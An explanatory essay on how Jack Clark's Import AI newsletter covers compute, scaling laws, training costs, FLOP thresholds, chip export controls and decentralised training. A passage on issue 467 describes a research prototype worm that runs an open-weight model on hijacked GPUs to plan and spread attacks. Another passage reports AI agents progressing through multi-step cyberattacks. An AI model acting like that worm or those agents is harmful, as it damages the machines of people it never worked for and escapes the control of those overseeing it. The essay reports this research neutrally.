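# Import AI on Compute, Scaling, Chips and Export Controls

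## The newsletter, its author and why it follows computing power

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016. Most issues cover new research papers. Clark also often writes about how much computing power goes into training AI systems, what it costs, who has it, and whether governments can steer AI by controlling it.

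Clark's first *Import AI*, of 1 August 2016, held fewer than a dozen items, most of them two or three sentences long. One covered a way to train a certain kind of neural network faster, and another mentioned Google's use of machine learning to cut its data centres' power consumption. Clark calls the newsletter weekly, and it reached issue 467 in 2026, an average of slightly less than one a week over about ten years. An older biography on Clark's *About* page gives 70,000 weekly readers. A more recent one, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the United Nations programme AI for Good, gives more than 100,000. Reporters are among them, and one article credits the newsletter with being first to flag a paper.

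He says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes that closing gaps in what people know will help societies stay stable as the technology changes.

### How to read an item

An item today has a headline, a one-line explanation, a summary with long quotations from the source, a comment under the heading "Why this matters", and a link to the source. Issues usually end with a short science-fiction story by Clark. The early issues had no "Why this matters" heading, and Clark gave his opinion in the same paragraph as the news, sometimes in a single dry sentence.

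His views on compute (the usual shorthand for computing power) are therefore scattered across hundreds of comments and a few longer essays, and it matters when he wrote each one. In issue 4, in August 2016, Clark called data "the crude oil of AI", the raw material without which nobody can develop anything. In issue 10, he wrote that modern AI "is tremendously expensive and requires vast hardware investments", so access to data was not enough. Someone who read only the first passage would conclude that he thinks data is the bottleneck.

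The summaries are more likely to mislead, because Clark often reports an argument at length without adopting it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, argues that once machines do most work, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check it. Clark spent several paragraphs on the paper in *Import AI 447* (2026). In a sidenote that someone quoting only the summary would miss, he asked whether the paper was partly "theory slop", since some of the economics felt to him as if an AI had written it for show. He still drew a policy lesson from the paper.

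An item on compute prices in Clark's *Import AI 467* (2026) is less clear about his own view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that smarter models will push up the price of the chips they run on. Patel estimated that if one Nvidia H100 chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate. (That implies a going rate of about $17,000 a year, or roughly $2 an hour.) Clark commented that economics will get strange as AI systems bid up the price of computers, but he framed this as the implication of Patel's post. He evidently found the argument worth passing on and raised no objection to it, which is some evidence of what he thinks, but much weaker evidence than a forecast of his own would be.

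### From reporting on computers to renting them by the billion

Clark covered computer hardware before he covered AI. He says he was "the world's only distributed systems reporter" at The Register, a British technology news site. A distributed system is a group of computers that share one job over a network, and training a large AI model is an extreme case. AI for Good also mentions his detailed reporting on supercomputers. He then moved to Bloomberg, where he covered neural networks, the software behind modern AI.

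Three weeks after starting *Import AI*, Clark (2016) announced in its fourth issue, on 22 August 2016, that he was joining OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. His first title was Strategy and Communications Director, a job he described as explaining AI to the world, including regulators. He said he would continue the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director. He also helped found Stanford University's AI Index, which tracks the field's progress in numbers, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024.

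Anthropic grew out of a disagreement at OpenAI over how to build AI. According to Digital Journal's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026), the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and launched Anthropic four weeks later. Clark, one of the co-founders, became its head of policy. His website still gives that title, but in March 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead the Anthropic Institute, an in-house body that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, and become Head of Public Benefit. He still held that post in September 2026, when *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported on an interview with him for the US broadcaster NPR.

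This bears on compute because Anthropic is one of the world's largest buyers of it. The company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, which required it to disclose its finances. It told investors that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Compute was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

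Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its bills. Forlini put its pledges for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Two weeks later the company amended the filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put its total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of them for computing. The two totals may not cover the same items, but with either one, the company is betting that more compute will keep bringing returns.

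Anthropic mostly rents chips rather than buying them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of the capacity, SpaceX supplies more, and Anthropic has begun leasing data centres set up for its own use. The three big suppliers also invest in Anthropic, use its models and sell competing ones. To avoid depending on any one supplier, Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD.

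Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, whose models appear in Clark's newsletter. One study he described in issue 447 tested AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 alongside others built on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) examines what Anthropic's listing documents disclose about China. Anthropic warned investors that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions move faster. It also told them that US limits on chip exports had already changed how the world's chip supply is distributed, and that further changes could alter what Anthropic pays. Clark is therefore an officer of a company with a financial stake in the rules he writes about, and this conflict of interest matters most when the subject is chips for China.

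### One model, ten thousand chips

The subject's vocabulary is easiest to learn from the example of an imaginary data centre, the size of several warehouses, where 10,000 chips work on one AI model for a little over three months.

Each chip is an *accelerator*, built to do many simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor handles a varied list of tasks a few at a time, which suits a laptop but would be far too slow here. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend chips are a Chinese alternative. Clark followed this market from the start. In issue 7 he reported that Intel was buying the chip company Movidius, weeks after taking over another, Nervana. In issue 10 he noted that Amazon now rented out machines with up to eight Nvidia accelerators, and correctly guessed that GPUs would remain "the standard workhorse for AI for years to come".

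The model is a very long list of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. At the start they are random and the model is useless. In issue 4 of *Import AI*, Clark used plumbing as an analogy for training. He described a stack of layers, each holding many vessels, with pipes between them. Liquid flows from the bottom of the stack to the top, then washes back down and changes a number attached to each vessel. For a language model, the upward flow turns a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. The downward flow carries the error in that guess, and each parameter shifts slightly to make the next guess better. The chips repeat this over trillions of words, each doing part of the work. They must constantly exchange corrections, so engineers put them close together and join them with very fast links.

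The whole computation, from random numbers to finished model, is a *training run*. Its size is a count of arithmetic steps. One step, such as multiplying two numbers, is a *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation. The total is a plain product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, which is less than 100 per cent because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If each of the 10,000 chips has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the rating of an H100, and utilisation is 40 per cent, a run of a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, takes 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time if utilisation stayed the same. Lawmakers who attach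 duties to models above a certain size use this total to measure size.

People use the word *compute* in two easily confused ways. A model's compute is the total just worked out, which has already been used. A company's or country's compute is the stock of machines it has available for the next run. A legal threshold applies to the total used, while a rule about who may buy chips applies to the stock of machines.

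A finished model that ranks among the most capable in the world is a *frontier model* until better ones displace it. Its owner can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish them. A model with published parameters is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, and its maker cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

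Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. In issue 467, Clark described a prototype computer worm, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, that carries an open-weight model small enough to run on a single accelerator. The worm hijacks the graphics chip of an infected machine, runs the model there, and uses it to plan an attack on the next machine. It found weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, exploited those about 53 per cent of the time, and copied itself after 88 per cent of those exploits, so a full attack worked a little more than a third of the time. Clark commented on an internet full of attacking and defending agents and drew no conclusion about compute policy, but it follows that a government could not detect this worm by watching large data centres.

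*Export controls* are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. If the imagined data centre stood in China, its owner would need a US licence to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. US export law can also cover AI models. In June 2026, as Zhou recounted, the US Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

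### Two claims to test

Most of the debatable points in Clark's coverage rest on two claims. The first is that access to compute largely decides who reaches the frontier. As early as issue 10, Clark presented opposing views on this from two Google researchers. Nando de Freitas said he was worried that £20,000 bought only three machines for AI research, while companies typically ran experiments on hundreds or thousands. François Chollet answered that hardware was "the least of our worries" and that good open datasets mattered far more. Clark's view was closer to de Freitas's. He thought having data would not get anyone far without the means to use it on "large pools of infrastructure".

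The word "largely" allows for the influence of talent, data and clever methods. A laboratory that repeatedly matched the leaders on a small fraction of their compute would refute the claim. Besides the size of the bills, the evidence for it includes scaling laws, which are formulas researchers have fitted to predict how a model improves as its training grows.

The second claim is that policy resting on control of compute may not last. Such policy appeals because the data centre in the picture is large, draws a great deal of electricity, and holds chips that only a few companies can make. In issue 467 Clark welcomed a statement in which some 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and he wrote about the need for mechanisms to control its speed. The statement did not single out chips, but they are an obvious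 basis for such a mechanism because an inspector can count chips much more easily than monitor algorithms.

But each of those features could change. Engineers may learn to train one model across many scattered sites, which would leave no single building to inspect. Better methods may reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, which could keep a capable model below a fixed threshold. China may make enough good accelerators that American export licences no longer matter much.

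The two claims can both be true. Compute could decide who leads in any given year while governments gradually lose the ability to control it. The first claim gives some support to the second, because the more compute matters, the harder those without it will work to get around the controls. The second claim would be wrong if the workarounds stayed so slow or expensive that anyone using them fell further behind each year.

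## Compute as the driver and the cost of AI progress

Access to compute can largely decide who reaches the frontier only if more compute reliably produces better models. There is good evidence that it does for language models, and the same evidence explains why costs grow so fast.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law can predict a model's performance from its size, training data or compute. Researchers usually measure this by the model's *loss*. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

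Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

L(C) = (C<sub>0</sub> ÷ C)<sup>0.05</sup>

C is the compute, and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant of about 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. For a run of one petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. A run ten times larger gives 2.37, or about 11 tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, because 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

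The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget. It fitted the results across eight orders of magnitude of compute, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero. The formula predicts only loss, not how much a given cut in loss improves a skill such as programming.

A fixed compute budget must be divided between model size and training data, so a larger model has to train on less text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for computing the correction, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size: for ten times the compute, about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models*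 (2026) points out that this advice looks odd at first, since in Kaplan's own fits the loss falls faster with added data than with added parameters.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In one of their three methods, they trained models of various sizes with the same compute budget and looked for the size with the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times the model size and 3.2 times the text. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of each correction shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every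 model, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an earlier model, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and, at a quarter of the size, is also much cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

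Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better, so compute alone does not determine how good a model is. A scaling law describes how performance improves with compute under a particular training method, and a better method shifts the whole curve. A laboratory with fewer chips can therefore catch up with a richer one by finding such a method, but the richer one can copy it and then apply its larger budget.

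### How the idea entered the newsletter

Two years before the scaling laws, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000 times. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise. The chart behind the figure, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition network to a program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI counted the arithmetic in each model directly where possible. Otherwise it estimated the total from the chips and the training time, usually assuming 33 per cent utilisation. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

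The chart plots compute against the date, so it shows how much compute developers used but not how much their systems improved. Some people took the data as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner, but Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that it could just as easily suggest the opposite. If a few years of progress needed 300,000 times the compute, progress is expensive, and it should slow when budgets stop growing. OpenAI's own notes give another reason for caution. Training the original transformer, whose design GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all use, took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet.

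*Import AI* had no item on the analysis in its next two issues, although Clark worked at OpenAI. In issue 99, that June, he reported on OpenAI's first GPT model and was struck by how much it had learned "naively from large amounts of data", but he did not mention compute. But in issue 94, in mid-May 2018, he had written in passing that more computers would let people train "larger (and therefore more capable) models". In issue 96 he coined the phrase "Big Empiricism" for research that tests a known technique at enormous scale. He thought AI science was splitting between many organisations doing basic research and a few, typically wealthy, asking questions that only very large computers could answer.

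By 2020 Clark was taking part in the work himself, as a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling-law experiments. Dario Amodei had guided those experiments before he co-founded Anthropic. The company's founders staked their careers, and later investors' money, on the scaling curve, which is relevant when Clark reports that the curve continues.

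A year later, in *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) covered a Google image-recognition system trained on three billion images. His headline was "The scaling will continue until performance saturates", to which he added "not for a while, apparently". He was most interested in the finding that larger networks also learned more efficiently, as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text.

### Games, robots and cyberattacks

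Clark has since applied the language of scaling to fields where the evidence is thinner. A scaling law in compute would let someone predict how much better a system would perform with ten times the compute, but a trend over time shows only that later systems did better, which could be due to compute, data, better methods or all three.

The best of these cases is in *Import AI 305* (October 2022), where Clark described experiments at Goethe University with programs that learn Connect Four and Pentago by playing. Playing strength rose as a power law with the size of the neural network, but only when the researchers had compute to spare and trained each network until it stopped improving. So this is a real scaling law, but in network size rather than compute. The researchers extrapolated from it that DeepMind's Go programs had probably used networks that were too small. Clark's headline was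 suitably careful: "We might have figured out some 'scaling laws' for reinforcement learning".

Clark's robotics items in issue 466 include no formula. In August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not make a four-legged robot carry out a set of tasks, while people working with the model needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Clark attributed this to "merely" scaling up Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Anthropic credited "much more general scaling". The improvement is large, but the comparison covers two models, has no compute figure for either, and comes from Clark's employer.

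The same issue covered Sunday, a start-up whose robots fold laundry with a 99.1 per cent success rate. Sunday found that as its base model grew stronger, what the model learned from a small amount of the company's own data transferred better to unfamiliar homes. Clark called this the "bitter lesson", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat hand-built expertise. Sunday's result fits that argument, but one company's success with one larger model cannot show how the returns change with compute.

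In issue 450, Clark reported that AI agents completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step cyberattack in August 2024 and 9.8 by February 2026, with 22 in the best single run. Because these figures compare models by date, nobody can use them to work out how much of the gain came from larger training runs, or how much a limit on training compute would slow attackers down.

### What a place at the frontier costs

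In April 2024, *Import AI 367* covered a report that Microsoft and OpenAI planned a roughly $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, which would draw several gigawatts of electricity. Clark concluded that "AI policy will eventually be industrial policy". He argued that at that level of spending, AI would come to resemble oil or mining, with very few participants, heavy regulation and close ties to governments.

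He compared this with a much cheaper model, DBRX, an open-weight model that the data company Databricks had trained for about $10 million on roughly 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips over two months. DBRX roughly matched GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, so Clark put open models about a year and a half behind closed ones. He described an open frontier and a closed one, with the open one costing perhaps a tenth as much. He doubted that anyone would openly release a model that cost $1 billion, let alone $10 billion or $100 billion.

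The forecast about money has held up well. The $900.9 billion of obligations in Anthropic's amended filing is nine times the reported price of Stargate, and the story about Stargate did not mention Anthropic. According to *AI scaling*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

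But the concentration of compute is more complicated than the oil comparison suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Other organisations had most of it, so owning a great deal of compute has not been enough to put a company at the front of the field.

Open models have also kept up better than Clark expected. In issue 465 (2026), he reported on a UK AI Security Institute study of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cybersecurity tasks, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The same issue covered Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 21 times as many as DBRX. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights and conceded that the model still trailed the best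 ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The two estimates of the gap are not strictly comparable. The 2024 estimate is based on a single model's general performance, while the institute tested only cybersecurity, where the gap was wider on long attacks than on narrow tasks. Clark suspects that open models look better on benchmarks than they are, and thinks Kimi K3 has some of the brittleness of a model tuned for tests. Even so, a lag of months is different from a lag of a year and a half. Clark wrote that such models "completely change" AI policy built on control of a few companies.

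His doubt about billion-dollar releases could still be correct. He was writing about cost, and Moonshot's announcement, as he relayed it, included no cost figure for Kimi K3. If better methods, such as DeepSeek's, let a developer come within months of the frontier for far less than $1 billion, the gap can close without anyone giving away a billion-dollar model. In that case, his mistake was to assume that a cheap model would stay far behind.

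### If a chip could do an engineer's work

So far the cost of compute has risen because developers use more of it. In issue 467, Dwarkesh Patel predicts that each chip will also become more expensive. His prediction depends on employers bidding against each other. If an H100 could replace an engineer paid $250,000 a year, employers would gain by renting it for anything less than that salary, so they would bid the rent up to nearly $250,000 a year. That is about $28 for each of the year's 8,760 hours, compared with roughly $2 an hour now. Patel expects less valuable uses, such as generating short videos, to be "priced out".

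This only works if supply cannot grow quickly. Rents of $28 an hour would make a new chip factory very profitable, and Patel accepts that the high price would be temporary, because robots would eventually build chips for little more than the cost of the raw materials. Supply could catch up sooner than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 16, about as much as the price rises in Patel's account. The high price would last only if demand grew about as fast.

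On the demand side, Patel assumes the engineer's salary stays at $250,000. The first few thousand artificial engineers might command that much, but ten million would compete with human engineers and with each other, and the value of an extra one would fall unless there were much more software worth writing. Patel also assumes that the gain goes to the chip's owner. If only one company had a good enough model, it could keep most of the gain as profit and pay an ordinary rent for its chips. The rent would rise to Patel's level only if many companies had such a model and were short of chips.

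One simplification makes his estimate too low. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and a chip can run for all 8,760, so a chip that matched an engineer hour for hour would do the work of more than four engineers.

Early signs support Patel. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The H100 has also kept its price surprisingly well, even though much faster chips have gone on sale since early 2024. By a rough calculation, Databricks' $10 million works out at a little over $2 per chip-hour at that time, close to the current rate. However, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so suppliers are getting more work out of each unit of computing power. A fifteenfold rise seems possible for a while if models reach the level Patel describes, but it is a poor basis for a long-term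 budget.

Academic researchers would be among the first to suffer. A university group that rented 64 chips for a month would pay about $1.3 million instead of about $90,000. In a later addition to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI advised policymakers to consider increasing funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive. Clark had similar worries at the time. In issue 95 he questioned whether the US should leave most AI development to the private sector. He noted that companies were hiring away many of academia's most creative professors just as student numbers boomed, but he did not propose that the government buy computers for the researchers who stayed.

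## Measuring and limiting compute, and the challenge from distributed training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for compute governance, which means using computing power to monitor, restrict or support AI development. Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy easily. Large training runs are therefore detectable, since they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and operations. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print the circuits.

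Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let governments see who is building what, steer compute towards uses they favour, and enforce rules. Their milder proposals include a registry of AI chips and a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs. A more drastic proposal would require several parties to consent before a risky run could start. The co-authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. They concede that better algorithms, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and evasion could weaken such controls. They want small-scale computing left alone, partly to protect privacy.

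Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and track them over time. One suggested pilot project was to monitor who controls the talent, data and computing resources behind AI, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such work, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

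The 2021 paper also said that governments should examine what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. A rule about training compute needs that kind of access, because an outsider cannot tell from a finished model how many FLOPs its training used. The paper supports measuring compute in general, but it was not an early call for thresholds.

### What a threshold costs to reach

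President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and show how they had tested them. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from intruders and report serious incidents.

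President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025. The European duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold.

In March 2024 Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both numbers into money:

cost = total FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, doing arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip then does 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. A total of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million, and 10<sup>26</sup> costs ten times as much. Clark rounded these costs to $7 million and $70 million for the newsletter. In the longer post he added 50 per cent for bugs and other problems, which gives $10.4 million and $104 million.

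The 8-bit assumption matters because an H100 runs about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which doubles the chip-hours. Cost also rises in proportion to the rental price, as the last row shows with the $28 an hour implied by Patel's forecast.

| Assumptions | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10<sup>25</sup> | Cost of 10<sup>25</sup> | Cost of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation (Clark) | $2 | 3.5 million | $6.9 million | $69 million |
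| A100, 16-bit, 60% utilisation (Clark) | $0.80 | 14.8 million | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | $2 | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation, Patel's price | $28 | 3.5 million | $97 million | $972 million |

At 2024 prices the answers differ by at most a factor of two, so Clark's figure is a sound estimate of the cost of renting compute for one final run. It leaves out salaries, data and all earlier experiments.

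Clark concluded that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. He guessed that Mistral, a French company, was among them. It is hard to say whether he was right without knowing what the drafters expected, but several developers have certainly crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models and each from a different developer, at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

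Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that their problems are inherent. In his view, compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover ever smaller companies unless lawmakers raise it. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute, so a rising threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. As an example, he said that models with 8 billion parameters had matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. He added that OpenAI's o1 models improved by using more compute on each answer, which a measure of training compute does not include.

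California legislators tried to account for falling compute prices in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A later draft covered models that used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and also cost more than $100 million, which is close to Clark's figure with the allowance for bugs. As compute got cheaper, the cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold, but it would not have addressed Ball's point about efficiency.

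### Training without the big building

Clark's own objection is that training may not have to happen in one place. In *Import AI 349*, titled "Distributed training breaks AI policy", Clark (2023) thought policymakers were assuming that the most capable models need the most compute, and that this compute has to sit in one place because the chips need very fast links. If so, a government that watches the largest data centres will know who is building the most capable models. That approach fails if slow links between distant sites are good enough, because a developer can then assemble the same compute from clusters too small to attract attention.

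DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, prompted this. In ordinary training across several groups of chips, each group has a copy of the model and works through its share of a batch of text. The groups then swap corrections before any of them starts the next batch. This is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculated that at 60 megabits a second, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. A full run needs some 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

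DiLoCo makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same parameters, trains alone on its own data for up to 500 steps, and then sends out the net change in each parameter. A second optimisation step averages the changes from all the sites, gives extra weight to directions that persist from round to round, and updates the shared model. Each site then resumes training from the updated model. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years of communication to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months.

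The DeepMind researchers reported slightly better results than with constant exchanges, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters, which Clark called "one big caveat". He also asked whether the method would work with billions of parameters, and how much performance would decline as the number of sites grew. In July 2024, he reported in *Import AI 380* that a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Cambridge had trained almost as well across scattered machines as in one place, but he still warned that the result was weak evidence about the largest models.

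Import AI (2025) reported a more encouraging later result from Google researchers, who found that a well-tuned DiLoCo "scales better" than ordinary training as models grow. However, Epoch AI calculated from Google's results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the same penalty applied at every further eightfold increase, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

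DiPaCo, which Clark covered in issue 367, goes further and divides up the model itself. Each document takes one path through a network of modules, so no site has to hold the whole model. In Google's test, paths of 150 million parameters matched a conventional model of 1.3 billion and finished in 45 per cent less time. Clark argued that because Google wanted models too big for any one data centre, it would have to develop techniques that "inherently break" policies aimed at large data centres.

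A regulator can still keep track of Google when it trains a model in five places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, as the paper defines it, one organisation coordinates a run across its own or rented sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their machines with no central body in charge. Better drafting would let a law cover distributed training. Biden's order required reports on large clusters but counted only machines in a single data centre, although Sastry and colleagues had already defined a cluster as any compute that works as one system, wherever its parts are.

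### INTELLECT-1 and Clark's forecasts

Decentralised training is a more serious difficulty. Clark's main evidence for it was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens with contributors in several countries. Clark reported in issue 393 of Import AI that utilisation fell from 43 per cent without communication between sites to 41.4 per cent across the United States, 37.1 per cent across the Atlantic and 36.2 per cent worldwide. According to Epoch AI, the sites worked alone for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for seven. Working 38 minutes out of every 45 would lower utilisation from 43 to 36.3 per cent, so waiting for the network explains nearly all of the worldwide loss.

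INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model. It scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25. Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 35.1 and its successor 45.3. Training across distant locations was probably not the main reason for the weak performance. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

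Clark saw two consequences for policy. A government can track cloud customers who rent 5,000 chips, but it would struggle to track everyone with 100. Companies under export controls, such as China's DeepSeek, could also pool the chips they have. Pooling doesn't increase a country's total stock, however. It would help most where many owners have a few chips each, and those owners would have to agree on a joint model.

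In the same issue Clark guessed that the first distributed run of a 30-billion-parameter model would come by April 2025. That month, in *Import AI 409*, Clark (2025) wrote "Prediction confirmed", because Prime Intellect had started work on the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2. But Prime Intellect was applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, QwQ-32B, rather than training a new one from scratch. In this kind of training, most machines generate attempts at problems, and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to adjust the model. The machines that generate attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter much less than in training from scratch.

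Clark made the forecast straight after describing two runs that built models from scratch, so a reader would naturally have expected a third. INTELLECT-2 does not count on that reading, because it started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. It may not even have improved on that model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seems to do worse, though they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause. Clark was still not far off, since by December 2025 Epoch AI listed Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters that Nous Research built from scratch.

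In the April issue of Import AI, Clark also forecast a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and this forecast was more accurate. The title of Clark (2025), *Import AI 418*, from 30 June, already includes the phrase "100b distributed training run". Covenant-72B, which is better documented, was under way in December. Clark reported the finished model in March 2026, so he was right about the start of the run and a little early about the result.

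### How far behind the frontier?

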